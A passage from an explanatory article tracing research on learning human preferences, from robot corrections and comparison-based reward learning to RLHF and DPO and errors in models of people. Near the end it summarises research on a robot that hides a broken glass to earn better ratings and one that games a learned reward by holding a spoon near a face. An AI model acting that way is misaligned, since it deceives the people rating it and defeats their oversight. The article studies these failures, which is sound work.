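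Wang and Fitzgerald also did not assume that a corrected movement is the best one possible. Someone who grabs a robot arm just before it hits a laptop wants to move it away quickly and may not care exactly where it goes. The correction shows that the new path is better than the planned one, but gives little information about paths far from both.

People also have to think a correction is worth the effort. If an arm carries a cup slightly too high, they may leave it alone, and under the 2017 rule the robot learns nothing unless someone pushes. The rule also treats each push separately. If someone pulls a cup away from a laptop, raises it by accident and then pushes it back down, the robot could conclude that they first wanted the cup higher and then changed their mind. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021) therefore had the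 robot learn from the whole sequence.

To correct a robot physically, a person has to be next to it, notice the mistake in time and have enough skill to fix it. Comparing two finished movements requires none of this, so someone who can't guide a seven-joint arm along the right path may still be able to say which of two paths they prefer.

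## 2016–2023: learning from comparisons, from driving experiments to language models

In the 2024 talk, Dragan said that Sadigh was doing "what I call RLHF before it was cool" at Berkeley. RLHF, the standard method for training chatbots, usually learns its reward from people's comparisons of two outputs. If interactive robotics researchers invented RLHF, it would be their field's largest contribution to AI.

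In 2023, Dragan dated Sadigh's work on comparisons to 2015 and 2016. But the main paper, *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues), appeared in July 2017, a month after researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the work that led to today's chatbots. These dates don't settle the matter, so to judge the remark it helps to know what each group built and whose work it used.

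### Choosing between two drives

Sadigh and colleagues wanted to learn how a person wants a car to drive. Demonstrations are a poor guide because people can show a car how they drive but not how they want it to drive, and few people can rate a manoeuvre with an exact number. The group therefore showed people two short simulated drives and asked which they preferred.

Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, her doctoral thesis, describes the method in full. (Her advisers were Sanjit Seshia and Shankar Sastry. Dragan sat on her committee and worked closely with her.) The reward is a weighted sum of five features, which cover the edges of the road, the lane, speed, heading and collisions. The algorithm starts with a uniform belief over the possible weights w and updates it after each answer with the noisily rational model:

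P(A preferred | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · (Φ_A − Φ_B))).

Φ_A and Φ_B add up the features along the two drives.

Suppose a passenger cares either only about speed or only about the gap to other cars, and both are equally likely. Drive A is 2 units faster than drive B, but its gap is 2 units smaller. A passenger who cares about speed picks A with probability 88%, and one who cares about the gap picks it with probability 12%. If the passenger picks A, the estimated probability that they care about speed rises from 50% to 88%. If A had been 2 units faster and its gap 2 units larger, either kind of passenger would have picked it with probability 88%, so the choice would have left the estimate at 50%.

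The group's main contribution was a way to find good questions. The algorithm searches for the pair of drives that maximises

min{E[1 − P(A preferred | w)], E[1 − P(B preferred | w)]},

where E is the average over the current belief. Sadigh calls this *volume removal*. If the possible weights fill a ball, each answer removes probability from the part of the ball that disagrees with it, and the algorithm maximises the amount removed by the less helpful answer. The first term is simply the overall probability that the person picks B, and the second is the probability that they pick A. The algorithm is therefore looking for a question whose answer it can't predict. In the example, the useful question scores 0.5 and the useless one scores 0.12.

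This objective has a flaw, because two identical drives would also score 0.5. To speed up the calculation, Sadigh replaced the formula with a simpler one that happens to give identical drives a score of 0. Information gain, which Mindermann and colleagues used to choose questions about reward functions, also avoids the problem, giving the useful question about 0.47 bits and the identical drives none. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) built on both measures and focused on questions people find easy to answer.

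The algorithm also generates the scene, including where another car starts and how it moves. The questions can therefore cover situations that ordinary driving data rarely contain, such as a choice between two bad outcomes. Sadigh proved that picking the best question at each step removes at least 95% as much volume as the best possible strategy, provided it uses three times as many questions. The proof ignores errors from sampling and optimisation.

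Sadigh compared the method with two alternatives, using a simulated user who had known weights and answered every question correctly. One alternative chose scenes at random and showed the best drive for each of two plausible sets of weights, and the other searched a fixed sample of questions. The new method's estimates were significantly closer to the true weights than those of either alternative. Its advantage over the fixed sample disappeared when the algorithms could choose feature differences directly instead of finding drives that produced them. Constructing questions therefore helped because realistic drives are hard to search through.

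Sadigh then asked people ten questions each, starting everyone from the same reference belief. The participants then rated drives based on their learned weights, slightly altered weights and very different ones. They tended to prefer the drive based on their learned weights. But most people ended up with very similar weights, so the study didn't show that the method could learn individual tastes. Sadigh blamed the features and the simulator. Ten questions may also have been too few to move the weights far from a shared starting point.

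### Ten questions at a time

The method was too slow for interactive use. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) reported that producing one driving question took 79 seconds on average. Bıyık and Sadigh proposed choosing ten questions at once, so the algorithm updated its belief and searched for questions less often.

The ten most uncertain questions may all be nearly the same, so the most successful version of Bıyık and Sadigh's algorithm begins with 500,000 random pairs of drives and keeps the 200 whose answers are hardest to predict. It then repeatedly finds the two most similar questions and discards the less informative one, until ten remain. This took 5.5 seconds per question. Because the algorithm chooses all ten questions before it sees any of their answers, it may need more questions overall. Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledged that the comparison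 of times favoured the new method, which sampled its pairs in advance.

Ten people answered 150 questions each about driving and about a simulated robot that throws a ball towards two baskets. About 70 answers were enough to produce safe and sensible driving. Most people again wanted similar driving, but one preferred a collision to leaving the road, and another regarded some collisions as near misses. In the throwing task, people clearly differed over which basket they wanted, so the method could learn individual preferences when they differed.

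The researchers still had to supply the features by hand. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020), another paper from Sadigh's group, dropped the assumption that the reward is a weighted sum but kept the active choice of questions. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), Biyik and Sadigh developed a more systematic way to make the questions in a batch differ from one another.

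### From simulated robots to chatbots

Other researchers had been learning rewards from people since at least 2008, when W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER. In TAMER, a person trains a machine by rewarding its behaviour, and the machine learns to predict those rewards. By 2012, Riad Akrour and colleagues and, separately, Aaron Wilson and colleagues had published methods that used comparisons instead. Akrour's group also assumed a reward that was linear in hand-made features, and their continuous tasks had only four degrees of freedom.

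In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wrote that they followed Akrour's basic approach and collected feedback much as Wilson's group had. They wanted to make this work with deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns a policy by trial and error over a very large number of steps. Their opening example was a robot cleaning a table, a task for which it isn't clear how to write a reward function.

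Their system repeats three steps in parallel. A policy acts in a simulated world and tries to maximise a predicted reward. A person watches pairs of one- to two-second clips and says which is better. A second neural network, the reward predictor, learns to give the preferred clips a higher total reward, using the same noisily rational formula as Sadigh's group.

People sometimes press the wrong button even when the question is easy. But if one clip is better by 10, the noisily rational model predicts that a person picks the worse one only about 0.005% of the time. Christiano and colleagues therefore added to the formula an assumed 10% chance that the answer is random, so the probability of a mistake never falls below 5%.

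With 700 comparisons from a person, the system did nearly as well on a set of simulated robot tasks as ordinary reinforcement learning did with the true reward. Results on Atari games, which took 5,500 comparisons, were more mixed. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in less than an hour. This was a better test of the method's purpose because nobody had a reward function for a backflip.

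When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward predictor learned only part of the true reward. In the game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless rallies. Collecting new comparisons during training let people correct such behaviour as it appeared.

OpenAI later applied the approach to language models, first for tasks such as summarising text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to general instructions, producing InstructGPT. Forty contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to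 adjust the language model so that it produced answers the reward model scored highly.

The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers in the network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues noted that these preferences were mostly those of the contractors and the researchers. In her experiments, Sadigh had instead tried to learn what one particular person wanted from a car.

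### What the two lines had in common

| | Sadigh and colleagues (2017) | Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) | Christiano and colleagues (2017) | Ouyang and colleagues (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Hand-made | Hand-made | Learned by a neural network | Learned by a language model |
| Estimate of the reward | Belief over all weights | Belief over all weights | Average of several networks, usually three | One reward model |
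| Choice of questions | Constructs the pair with the least predictable answer | Picks ten unpredictable, varied pairs | Picks pairs on which the networks disagree | Samples answers from the models |
| Amount of feedback | 10 questions per person | 150 questions per person | 700 comparisons for robot tasks, 5,500 for Atari | Rankings for 33,000 prompts |

All four learn a reward from comparisons and assume that people are noisily rational. Neither line of research originated that assumption, which goes back to a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry.

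InstructGPT made little use of the more distinctive parts of Sadigh's work, a full belief and carefully constructed questions. Christiano and colleagues had already found that their rough method of choosing questions made performance worse on some tasks. Their contractors took three to five seconds to answer a question, so one could have answered about 20 in the 79 seconds that Sadigh's original method needed to construct a single question. For an Atari game, they estimated about $36 of labour at the US minimum wage and $25 of computing, so better questions could not have saved much money. A car that has to learn from its owner can't ask thousands of questions, so Sadigh's approach suits it better.

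Her early experiments also did not use reinforcement learning, the "RL" in RLHF. The algorithm knew how the simulated car would respond to steering and acceleration, so it could compute a good drive directly once it had the weights. There is no such direct method for producing a good essay. A large part of Christiano and colleagues' contribution was getting a learned reward to work while a policy explored by trial and error and could exploit the reward's mistakes.

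The citations show little direct influence between the two groups. Christiano and colleagues did not cite Sadigh. They cited the paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and others, and wrote that their method could be seen as an instance of this Berkeley framework in which the person may only state preferences. That doesn't suggest they derived the method from the framework. They based their way of choosing questions partly on a 2014 paper by Christian Daniel and colleagues, published at Robotics: Science and Systems, the conference where Sadigh presented her paper three years later.

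In 2018, Bıyık and Sadigh cited Christiano and colleagues, along with Akrour and Wilson, but not TAMER. They also cited a 2016 workshop paper on learning from comparisons by Dragan, Srinivasa and two others, which makes Dragan's early date more plausible. Both groups were therefore building on the same earlier work on preferences. Ouyang and colleagues traced RLHF to Christiano's 2017 paper and a 2018 successor. Paul Christiano and Jan Leike co-wrote both the 2017 paper and the InstructGPT paper.

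Ouyang and colleagues also wrote that RLHF was first developed for "simple robots in simulated environments and Atari games". The 2017 paper came from OpenAI and DeepMind rather than robotics laboratories, and the simulated robots were standard test problems for reinforcement learning.

### Training without a separate reward model

A second connection to robotics came from Stanford. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. One of its senior authors, Chelsea Finn, leads a robot-learning group and had earlier used neural networks to learn rewards from demonstrations. Another, Christopher Manning, is a language researcher.

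The derivation of direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the usual goal of RLHF, which is to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − κ log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer and r is the reward. The model in training gives the answer probability π(y | x), and the reference model, a copy from before this stage, gives it probability π_ref(y | x). The second term penalises the model for moving away from the reference, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. (Rafailov and colleagues call it β, but it isn't the β that measures a person's reliability.)

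For any reward, earlier researchers had already worked out the best possible model:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / κ) / Z(x).

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the noisily rational formula again, but it now describes how the language model chooses answers, and it gives more weight to answers that were already likely under the reference model.

Suppose there are only two possible answers, A and B. The reference model gives A a probability of 20% and B 80%. A has a reward of 1, B has a reward of 0, and κ = 1. Then Z is 0.2 × e + 0.8 = 1.34, and the best model gives A a probability of 0.2 × e / 1.34, or 40.5%. For a real language model, Z is a sum over every possible answer, and there are far too many answers to compute it.

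Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round, so that it gives the reward in terms of the model:

r(x, y) = κ log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + κ log Z(x).

This still contains Z, but a comparison depends only on the difference between two rewards. Z is the same for both answers because they have the same prompt, so it cancels. In the example, A has become 2.02 times as probable as before, and B 0.744 times. The ratio of these numbers is 2.72, and its natural logarithm is 1, which is the original difference in reward. The reward difference can therefore be calculated from the two models' probabilities without knowing Z.

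The last step puts this difference into the noisily rational model and trains the language model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

−log σ(κ log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − κ log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))),

where y_w is the answer the person preferred, y_l is the other one, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). At the start, the model is the same as the reference, so both logarithms are 0 and it predicts each choice with probability 50%. Training then makes preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less so.

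The size of each change depends on how wrong the model is about the comparison. A comparison gets a weight of 0.12 if the model's implied reward is 2 higher for the preferred answer, and 0.88 if it is 2 higher for the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without these weights could make the language model degenerate.

In their experiments, which used models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than standard RLHF did. It matched or improved on existing methods in summarisation and in replying to single messages. It is much simpler to run, because the model doesn't have to generate new answers during training. A possible drawback, illustrated by the Pong example, is that people who compare only answers collected beforehand never see the mistakes that the model learns to make during training. Developers can collect new comparisons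 and repeat the process, but the basic method doesn't include this.

By 2025, DPO was well established among researchers. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) covers its variants, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) teaches it as an alternative to training a reward model. Neither work shows that most chatbots depended on DPO, and there appear to be no public figures on how many of the models in use in 2025 and 2026 were trained with it.

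### How much credit belongs to interactive robotics?

DPO is also a weak case for crediting human-robot interaction in particular, because any influence robotics had on its mathematics came from robot learning. Researchers in robot learning study how robots acquire skills from data, and a person may appear only as the source of that data. In human-robot interaction, how the person responds to the robot is part of the problem. DPO starts with a fixed list of comparisons and doesn't model how people will react to the language model's answers.

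The evidence suggests that interactive robotics researchers and language-model developers arrived at RLHF as a whole mostly in parallel, building on the same earlier work. Sadigh and Dragan were learning rewards from comparisons before language-model developers made the practice famous, so Dragan's remark is fair. But Akrour and Wilson had done so several years earlier, and InstructGPT developed from their work and Christiano's. Interactive robotics contributed a framework that Christiano and colleagues cited, and may also have had some influence through conversations that the references don't record. OpenAI would probably have built InstructGPT in much the same way without the driving experiments.

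## 2018–2024: errors in the model of the person

By 2018, researchers at Berkeley could use demonstrations, written rewards, pushes and comparisons to learn what people want, and each method had its own mathematics. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that one formula covers all of them. Every version of that formula depends on a model of how people choose, and in much of its other work in these years, the group studied what happens when that model is wrong.

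### One formula for many kinds of evidence

Jeon and colleagues treat whatever a person does as a choice from a set of options. The robot has to know what the options were. It also needs a *grounding*, which translates each option into a movement, because it can calculate the reward of a movement but not of a sentence or a press on a button. The probability that the person chooses option c is then

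P(c) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′))),

where ψ(c) is the movement that c stands for, r is its reward, and the sum runs over all the options c′. This is the noisily rational model again. Only the options and the grounding change from one kind of feedback to another:

| What the person does | What they could have done instead | Movement it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates a task | Give any other demonstration | The demonstrated movement |
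| Picks one of two movements | Pick the other | The chosen movement |
| Pushes the arm | Push it differently | The planned path, bent by the push |
| Writes a reward function | Write a different one | What the robot does in training with that reward |
| Switches the robot off | Let it continue | The movement so far, then standing still |

Suppose a robot with muddy wheels is heading for a door on the far side of a rug. Its owner may or may not mind mud on the rug, and the robot considers both equally likely:

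| Movement | Reward if she minds | Reward if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Across the rug to the door | −2 | 3 |
| Round the rug to the door | 2 | 2 |
| Stopping in front of the rug | 0 | 0 |

If the robot asks her to compare the two routes, she picks the way round with probability 98% if she minds the mud and 27% if she doesn't (with β = 1). Picking the way round therefore raises the robot's belief that she minds from 50% to 79%. If she instead switches the robot off as it reaches the rug, she is choosing between stopping it and letting it cross. She would switch it off with probability 88% if she minds and 5% if she doesn't, so the belief rises to 95%. Switching off is stronger evidence here because the robot then never reaches the door, and someone who didn't mind the mud would rarely accept that.

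The robot can also combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, and calculate which kind to ask for next. In experiments by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative at first, and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning. Some earlier systems had already used this order, and InstructGPT later did too. In the paper's acknowledgements, Jeon and colleagues thank Paul Christiano for comments on a draft, so the Berkeley group and the researchers behind RLHF had at least some contact by 2020.

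Jeon and colleagues suggested that a person's choice of feedback is also evidence. Someone who switches a robot off when she could have pushed it probably thinks a push wouldn't be enough. But the robot usually relies on a guess about which options she had. If she was across the room with only the switch in her hand, and the robot assumes she could have pushed it, it will conclude that its mistake was worse than it was.

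### What a tidy room reveals

People also leave evidence of what they want before the robot arrives. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) write in *Learning preferences by looking at the world* that a chore is meant to change the house, but most possible changes are undesirable. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) therefore had a robot infer what to leave alone from the state of its surroundings when it arrived.

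Suppose there are two equally short ways across a room, and one goes through the house of cards that Dragan worried about. Someone who doesn't care about the cards takes each way half the time, while someone who does care avoids them 95% of the time. After ten crossings, the probability that the cards are still standing is 0.5¹⁰, or 0.1%, if the person doesn't care, and 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, if they do. A robot that never saw the person move, and was initially 50% sure that they care, becomes 99.8% sure when it sees the cards still standing.

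The general formula is

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(past | θ),

where s₀ is the state in which the robot finds the room, θ lists the reward weights, and the sum covers every past that ends in s₀. The algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, starts with a guess at θ. For each possible past, it works out how to change the weights to make that past more probable, using a version of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. It then averages these changes, giving more weight to likelier pasts, and repeats. Finally, it adds the inferred reward to the one the designer wrote.

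Shah and colleagues tested the new algorithm in small simulated worlds against a robot that took its written reward literally and two designed to avoid side effects. In one world, the robot had to reach a door without damaging a toy train on a track. A robot penalised for any change to its surroundings broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. The robot using the new algorithm left the train alone. In another world, the written reward was zero everywhere, but someone had already put two apples in a basket, and the robot inferred that it should pick more. In a third, it inferred from a missing battery that the owner wanted the train to keep running, and supplied a new battery.

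The robot failed when a vase stood far from any route its owner would have taken. It drove over the vase, because the vase would have been intact whether or not she cared about it. When the robot wasn't given her starting point, its inference also included routes on which she would have had to walk round the vase, so it avoided the vase.

The robot also has to assume how long the person has been acting. After a single crossing, the standing cards would raise its belief only to 66%. In the experiments, the robot remained unsure when it assumed too short a past. When it assumed too long a past, it still learned what to avoid but was worse at learning what to do. For example, if it assumed the person had picked only two apples in 100 steps, it would infer that they didn't want apples very much.

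The researchers simulated the owner in these tests and supplied the features and rules of each world. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) replaced the hand-made features with learned ones and reported fairly good performance on simulated robot bodies from a small number of observed states. These methods still cannot infer some preferences because nobody had to act on them. Shah and colleagues gave the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people want but did not put there.

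### The doughnut shop

All of this assumes that people's choices follow their values, apart from random noise. Suppose a woman sets out for lunch at a café six minutes away, and passes a doughnut shop after four minutes. Lunch is worth 8 to her and a doughnut is worth 4, and she only has room for one. But she gives too much weight to whatever is close, so each option attracts her in proportion to its value divided by one plus the minutes until she gets it. (Economists call this hyperbolic discounting.)

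When she leaves home, the café's pull is 8/7, or about 1.1, and the doughnut's is 4/5, or 0.8, so she heads for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut's pull is 4 and the café's is 8/3, or about 2.7, so she goes in.

A robot considers two possibilities, her true values and the same values swapped. If it uses the noisily rational model with β = 1, this one stop raises its belief that she prefers doughnuts from 50% to 98%, and it becomes more certain each time she gives in. If she asks it to arrange lunch for next week, it will order doughnuts, although she would choose the café if it asked her in advance. A robot that applied the same noise to her pulls instead of her values would expect her to stop 79% of the time even if she preferred the café, so its belief that she prefers doughnuts would rise only to 56%.

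Someone who knows she gives in to doughnuts may take a longer road to avoid the shop. A robot that assumes she is noisily rational could then conclude that she dislikes doughnuts. Brown reports in *AI agents that do what we want* that Dragan gave a larger-scale example in a 2023 talk, citing a study that found Twitter's algorithm tended to suggest posts likely to make people angry. A system that treats every reaction as a preference makes the same mistake as the robot.

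However, a robot can sometimes learn more from irrational behaviour than from rational behaviour. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a choice between two rewards near a hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behaviour doesn't show which one is. An over-optimistic person risks the hole and heads for the larger reward. A robot that knows about the optimism can learn from this which reward is larger, so the harm comes mainly from having the wrong model of the person.

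### Why more behaviour doesn't settle it

Perhaps the robot could learn people's biases from data as well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone is not enough. They describe a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's skills and mistakes. The robot can observe only the result, p(R). Many pairs give the same result, and for the woman at the doughnut shop they include these:

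- She prefers the café and gives in to temptation.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at every moment, and succeeds.
- She wants nothing, and would behave this way whatever her reward was.
- She wants to avoid everything she does, and always picks the worst option.

These explanations imply the same behaviour in every situation, so watching her on other streets doesn't help tell them apart. The commuter on the highway was an easier case, because a different road could have separated the possible motives. Without some assumption about her planner, any reward could be hers. Whatever the robot does, it would then suffer at least half the maximum possible loss under some possible reward.

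The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. A program for "she wants exactly what she does" needs only a description of her behaviour and a little extra code. They argued that a sensible explanation is longer, because it has to distinguish her mistakes from her wishes. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner in the sensible explanation gives another of about the same length, in which she wants the opposite. This part of the argument is not fully formal, because program length depends on the programming language.

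They concluded that a robot needs *normative assumptions* about what people want or how they go wrong, and that it can't get these assumptions from observation. People must share some of them, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well human biases can be learned from a few weak assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way on similar tasks, and represented the planner by a neural network. One version trained the network on 7,000 simulated demonstrations with known rewards, then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce the behaviour in another 1,000. The other version used no known rewards but assumed that people are close to optimal. It first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the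 network and the rewards together.

The researchers simulated 12 kinds of walker, including tempted, short-sighted and overconfident ones. They scored each method by the share of the available reward that a robot could collect using the rewards the method had inferred. Assuming that walkers were perfect gave 67% on average, and assuming that they were noisily rational gave 80%. The network scored 90% when some rewards were known and 86% when it started as a perfect planner. The second version scored only 3% without that starting point, as one would expect from the impossibility result.

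Shah and colleagues still concluded that the benefit was much smaller than the loss from using a network, which plans only approximately. An exact planning algorithm scored 98% with perfect walkers, compared with 87% for the network trained on known rewards. But averages of the scores in the paper's appendix show that this depends on the walkers:

| | Six kinds without random errors | Six kinds with random errors |
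|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 96% | 48% |
| Network trained on known rewards | 87% | 92% |

The exact planner worked well with biases such as temptation but badly with noise, and real people have both. So the network did better than the conclusion suggests, at least in simulation. A bigger obstacle is that nobody has 7,000 demonstrations from a person whose wishes are already known.

More recently, theorists have accepted that several rewards will often fit the evidence, and have studied how much that matters. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) point out in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that most methods pick one of these rewards arbitrarily and treat it as the true one. Their own method instead chooses the answer with the smallest worst-case loss over all the rewards that fit. Suppose the evidence shows only that someone values one route between 0 and 4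 points more than another. A method that picks 0 could be wrong by 4, but one that picks 2 can't be wrong by more than 2. If an error of 2 is too large for the task, the robot needs more feedback.

Their algorithm handles only questions about how strongly someone prefers one policy to another, and they tested it in a proof-of-concept experiment. The guarantee also requires the true reward to be among those that fit. If the robot assumes that the woman at the doughnut shop acts optimally, it rules out her real preference before it calculates the worst case. The robot can allow for larger mistakes, but then many more rewards fit and the guarantee becomes weaker.

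### Cooking with a partner

A wrong model of the person can cause problems even when the robot knows the reward. Carroll, Shah and Ho (2019) studied this in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, using a simple environment based on the video game Overcooked. Two cooks, who receive the same score, put onions in a pot, wait for the soup, fetch a dish and serve it.

AI systems often learn games by playing with copies of themselves. This works well for a game like Go, where an opponent's mistakes rarely hurt a strong player. But in a cooperative game, a partner who does something unexpected can ruin the plan. If two copies have learned to walk clockwise round a narrow kitchen, a person who takes the place of one and walks the other way will block the other copy.

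Carroll and colleagues found that agents trained with copies of themselves did very well together. When paired with a model that imitated human play, these agents did significantly worse than agents trained to play with that model. The pattern was the same with real people, though weaker. The advantage came from adapting to what the partner did. A planning algorithm that took the partner into account also did better, but only if it had an exact model of that partner.

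Overcooked became a standard test. *BCR-DRL* (2024) reused the human models from 2019, and *CooT* (2025) had participants play with seven different agents in each of three kitchens. Testing with people is still more demanding, because an agent that plays well with the 2019 models has only learned to work with an approximation of a person.

One response is to train an agent to work with many different habits. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people. The agent trained with the paper's own method, CoMeDi, was the only one to score higher than an expert human partner, though the statistical evidence was thin (p = 0.045). But training with varied habits doesn't help when a person's goal differs from that of the training partners. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent whose training partners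 varied in skill and habits but all tried to maximise the game's score. When a person preferred to cook with tomatoes, the agent added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless.

### How much a small error matters

No model of people will ever be perfect, so it matters whether a nearly correct one is good enough. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one. They measured the model's error as its KL divergence from the person's real behaviour. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and it is 0 when they are the same.

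The discouraging theorem applies when actions can vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed model, any set of demonstrations and any limit on the model's error, however small, there is a possible person whom the model describes to within that limit in every situation and under every reward. The demonstrations are that person's most likely actions, yet the squared error in the reward inferred from them is more than half the largest possible.

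The proof changes the person's behaviour only at or very close to the actions the robot observed. Suppose the robot has seen someone turn the wheel by 10.0, 12.3 and 15.1 degrees. Changing the probabilities in a tiny interval around each angle hardly affects the person's overall behaviour, but all the robot's evidence lies in those intervals. Hong and colleagues acknowledged that such a person is contrived, because an angle almost identical to an observed one would be far less likely.

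The encouraging theorem gives the limit

E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2 / c) × E[KL(person ‖ model)],

where θ* is the true list of reward weights and θ̃ is the inferred one. It holds under these conditions:

- The robot picks the weights that make the demonstrations most probable, and a correct model would identify the true weights uniquely.
- The person's behaviour and the model are both *strongly log-concave* in the weights. If you plot the logarithm of an action's probability against the weights, the curve bends downwards everywhere, by at least an amount c > 0.
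- The error on the left is an average over possible sets of demonstrations, and the KL divergence on the right is an average over the situations the person actually encounters, given their true reward.

Roughly, log-concavity means that once raising a weight starts to make an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. If you already prefer chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better shouldn't make you switch to vanilla.

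Suppose a person cares about one feature, with a true weight of 1, and chooses between two options that differ by one unit of it. They choose with β = 1, but the robot assumes β = 1.3. The person picks the better option 73% of the time, while the model predicts 79% for the true weight. With plenty of data, the robot infers a weight of 0.77, a squared error of 0.05. If the possible weights range from −1 to 1, c is about 0.2 and the theorem limits the squared error to 0.09. If they range from −3 to 3, the limit is 0.5, which is much less informative. The wider range makes c smaller because the curve is flatter at extreme weights, where the person almost always makes the same choice.

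Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the reward, in simulated worlds with several biases or when real people played the game Lunar Lander. But they also found a simple navigation problem that violates log-concavity, a condition that Dragan said in 2023 "probably is not true of human behavior, but almost".

Even where the theorem holds, it limits only the error in the reward weights. Hong and colleagues noted that in some environments, even a small error in the reward can lead to a large loss when a robot acts on it. The theorem is also of little use for the woman at the doughnut shop, because the noisily rational model is far from her actual behaviour.

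### What evaluators see

A learned reward can also be wrong when people's answers are accurate. Tien and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on comparisons and then trained simulated robots to maximise those rewards. The reward models correctly predicted over 90% of preferences that they had not seen in training:

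| Task | Preferences predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96% | 10% | 80% |
| Feeding a person | 96% | 40% | 100% |
| Scratching an itch | 92% | 0% | 100% |

In the feeding task, the learned reward gave the robot trained on the true reward a score of 68.8 and the less successful robot 106.5. Comparisons show which behaviour people prefer, but not why. If the spoon is close to the person's face in every good example, the reward model may learn to reward closeness, and the robot can earn a high score by holding the spoon there without feeding anyone. The problem was worse when the reward model had irrelevant features to learn from, the preferences were noisy, or part of the situation was hidden.

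In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Lang and colleagues, including Dragan and Russell, studied evaluators who see only part of what happened. Suppose a robot breaks a glass in the kitchen while its owner is in the next room. If it hides the pieces, she gives it the same rating as a robot that broke nothing, and a higher rating than a robot that tells her about the broken glass. Training on her ratings therefore rewards hiding the pieces. It can also reward wasting time to make a good impression, for instance by carrying every clean glass past her.

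Lang and colleagues called the first behaviour deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They proved that, under certain conditions, a policy produced by ordinary RLHF with such an evaluator must either be truly the best or show at least one of them. This can happen even though the owner judges sensibly from what she can see. A robot could correct for it with an accurate model of what she saw and what she assumed about the rest. Sometimes this is enough to work out what she wants, but in other cases several answers remain possible.

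### Could language models supply the missing model?

In the same 2023 talk, Dragan said she had long been trying to model people, with very little progress. She hoped that large models' understanding of human behaviour might help, but presented no test of this.

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is about a robot that sees only what people do. Language models also learn from what people write, including regrets, excuses, advice and complaints about other people's choices. For example, someone who writes that they meant to have a proper lunch but bought a doughnut again is saying that the doughnut was the mistake. A language model could learn to recognise temptation from many such remarks, without a researcher writing a formula for it.

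This still needs normative assumptions, which it takes from the text by assuming that what people say about their mistakes is usually right. That is often reasonable, but people also make excuses and tell others what they want to hear. A language model's ability to predict behaviour well isn't enough either. Armstrong and Mindermann assumed that the robot could predict the person perfectly, and the reward was still undetermined.

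General knowledge of people may also be wrong about a particular person. Most people who stop for a doughnut on the way to lunch may be giving in to temptation, but this woman may have changed her mind. Even a language model that understands people well can't interpret the owner's rating without knowing what she could see from the next room. To test Dragan's hope directly, researchers would need people whose wishes they could establish independently. They would then have to check whether a language model's account of those people's biases led to more accurate rewards than the noisily rational formula.

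## 2017–2026: where the researchers went

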